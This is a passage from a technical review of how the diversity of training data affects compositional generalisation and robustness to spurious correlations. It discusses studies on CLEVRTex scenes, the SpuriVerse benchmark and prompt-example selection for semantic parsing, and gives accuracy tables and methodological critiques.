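Adding combinations did improve accuracy on new ones. Accuracy rose in one series where the researchers increased the number of values while leaving out only one partner for each and keeping the number of images fixed. It also rose in a second series where they kept the number of values fixed and added partners, but the main text does not say whether the number of images stayed the same there.

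Neither series separates the effect of coverage from that of correlation. If all the training combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the two attributes is log₂(n / k), so adding partners always raises coverage and lowers the correlation.

| Values per attribute | Partners per value | Combinations covered | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 9 | 1.58 bits |
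| 3 | 2 | 6 of 9 | 0.58 bits |
| 10 | 5 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 bit |
| 10 | 9 | 90 of 100 | 0.15 bits |

The networks had to be trained on a large share of the combinations to do well on the rest. With fewer than 10% in training, accuracy on the rest was no better than chance. With 25–75%, it was about 60–80%, and it exceeded 90% on most datasets only with more than 75%. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test set to decide which version of each network to keep.

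In principle, far fewer combinations could be enough. Suppose a network's internal representation of a red square is always the sum of one list of numbers for "red" and another for "square". The paper proves that, if these lists are sufficiently independent, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to identify every new combination. ResNet-50 came close to this additive arrangement only after training on most of the combinations. Networks pretrained on large image collections, such as CLIP and DINOv2, partly had this arrangement and did better than a network trained from scratch, but they still improved with more varied combinations.

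### Questions about scenes with several objects

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) controlled the amount of data more strictly. The researchers generated scenes with several objects in three styles and asked questions about them. Shape, size and material give 192 possible objects in the CLEVRTex style. The researchers reserved 20% of these for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. For Super-CLEVR, which has many more possible objects, they trained on 10%, 5% or 1%. Every full training set had 40,000 images.

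The next table gives accuracy on scenes made of the reserved objects. DINOv2 processed the images, and the researchers trained a second network to answer the questions.

| Scene style | Most varied training set | Middle | Least varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Super-CLEVR | 68.1% | 63.0% | 51.7% |
| MOVi-C | 60.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% |

Accuracy on familiar objects, by contrast, rose as the training set became less varied, because the model had fewer combinations to learn. A developer who looked only at an IID test would therefore prefer the training set that generalises worst.

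Poor vision explains only some of the errors. Kapl and colleagues also trained a model that received the true properties of every object instead of the image. On new CLEVRTex objects, it was almost always right after the most varied training, but its accuracy was about 80% at best after the least varied. The part of the system that answers questions had evidently learned rules that only worked for familiar combinations.

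More variety could also make up for having fewer images. For nearly all models, about 16,000 images from the most varied set gave results at least as good as 40,000 from the middle set. But variety helped little when the dataset was small. On MOVi-C, the three levels of variety gave similar results with up to about 8,000 images, and the models barely beat one given only the questions.

The paper mainly studies a different remedy, object-centric representations, which describe an image as a short list of objects instead of a grid of patches. With a small question-answering network, this raised accuracy on new CLEVRTex objects from 58.8% to 71.1% for the middle training set. With a larger network, the gain was only three points for that set and almost zero for the least varied set (55.4% to 55.5%).

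### Training on many different shortcuts

A dataset can also be diverse in the shortcuts it trains a model to resist. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* whether a model that learns to resist some spurious correlations will also resist others. Unlike diversity of program structure, this kind of diversity doesn't require examples built from parts that can be recombined.

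GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. When asked, it attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these attributions. In one case, an umbrella might lead a model to say the weather is rainy when the sun is shining.

To check these explanations, the researchers generated twenty images for each question, ten with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored 30 points lower when the feature was present. That left 124 correlations, each with one original question and ten generated images, for a total of 1,364 items.

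The best of 15 models got 37.9% of the original questions right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored 64–85%. The scores were low partly because the researchers chose items that GPT-4o had failed. On the generated images, GPT-4o scored 47.0%, and the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%. All these models are now much weaker than the strongest current ones.

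Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table shows averages over five random splits of the data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, unseen correlations | Llama 3.2, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
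| Original misleading questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary, mixed | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations. Training on the same number of ordinary questions helped much less, so the amount of training does not explain the gain. Learning the look of generated images cannot explain it either, because the unseen items in the table are original pictures. The exact figures are uncertain because each division tested only about 25 correlations.

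Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts to answer such questions and do worse without them. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In every misleading item, the answer suggested by the most striking feature is wrong, so a model could do well by avoiding that answer. Doing so would help on unseen correlations but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The mixed training set, which contains both kinds of item, reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

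The experiment also does not show that the variety of correlations was responsible. In a further test, the researchers kept the total number of training items fixed and replaced ordinary questions with misleading ones. Accuracy on unseen correlations rose with the number of different correlations, but so did the share of misleading items. A better test would compare, say, 80 images from eight correlations with 80 images from 80 correlations.

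Warning the models in the prompt had some effect. When GPT-4o was instructed to describe possible misleading features and answer without using them, its accuracy on the original items rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

### Training language models after pre-training

Levy and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 with three examples in each prompt. The runs used the same questions and differed only in how the researchers chose the prompt examples. The table gives exact match on GeoQuery.

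| Prompt examples in training | Prompt examples in testing | IID test | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Most similar | Most similar | 90.7% | 54.7% |
| Random | Most similar | 93.0% | 84.6% |
| Random | Random | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Covering single symbols | Covering subtrees | 93.1% | 85.9% |

Training with the most similar examples badly hurt performance on new templates. Levy and colleagues explain that the model learns to copy large pieces of the examples in its prompt, because those pieces are usually right in training. This shortcut is barely visible in the IID test results. The third row shows that the drop comes from training, since similar examples at test time caused no such drop in a model trained with random ones. Less similar examples removed the shortcut, but selecting for variety added less than a point over choosing at random.

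This experiment covers only semantic parsing. Xiao and colleagues mention that diversity has shown promise in instruction tuning, where developers train a general language model on many kinds of written request, each paired with a good response. But neither Levy's experiment nor SpuriVerse shows whether a wider mix of tasks makes a better assistant. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of tasks while keeping the number, length, quality and difficulty of the examples the same. They would also need to separate variety of tasks from variety of solutions, because ten different proofs of one theorem add a different kind of variety than one proof each of ten theorems.

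### Free text and images have no agreed tree

A program's grammar largely determines its tree, so two researchers who list its bigrams should get nearly the same list, but a sentence can be divided in many ways. Gupta and colleagues tested three of these ways with Codex on semantic parsing, changing only the units that their scoring method counted. "Parse subtrees" here are pieces of the sentence's grammatical tree, not of the program's tree.

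| Unit | IID, chosen separately | IID, chosen as a set | New combinations, chosen separately | New combinations, chosen as a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 68.9% | 63.4% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| Sequences of up to four words | 67.1% | 68.9% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| Parse subtrees of up to four words | 65.5% | 68.6% | 50.0% | 61.2% |

Selecting examples for coverage lowered accuracy when the units were single words, but with larger units it raised accuracy on new combinations by 9 to 11 points. Testing only single words could therefore have led a researcher to conclude that diversity is harmful. However, Levy and colleagues got good results by covering words with a different algorithm and more examples per prompt, so the effect depends on more than the choice of unit.

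Using larger pieces of text does not always help, because the wording of a problem may not show the steps needed to solve it. For example, two mathematics problems about apples can require different calculations, and a problem about trains can require the same calculation as one of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses aspects that the text does not express. Embeddings have the same limitation, and it is also harder to tell what makes two embeddings similar.

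Generated images have a known list of attributes only because software drew the scenes. Even with such a list, the number of attribute combinations can be a misleading measure of diversity. Kapl and colleagues first planned to train on 80%, 40% and 20% of the objects in Super-CLEVR too, but found that new objects were then no harder than familiar ones, even with the 20% set, which had a quarter as many combinations as the 80% set. They think this is probably because the objects have many properties, some of which matter little for the questions.

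SpuriVerse has no such list of attributes, and its count of 124 correlations depends on how finely people divide them. Two of the researchers' six categories, misleading objects that usually occur together and objects that dominate the picture, contain 70% of the correlations. A correlation that was missing from training may therefore closely resemble one that was present. Holding out a whole category would test more directly whether the models had learned something general. Some categories also stretch the term "spurious correlation", because a model that mistakes a mannequin for a person may just have failed to distinguish the two.
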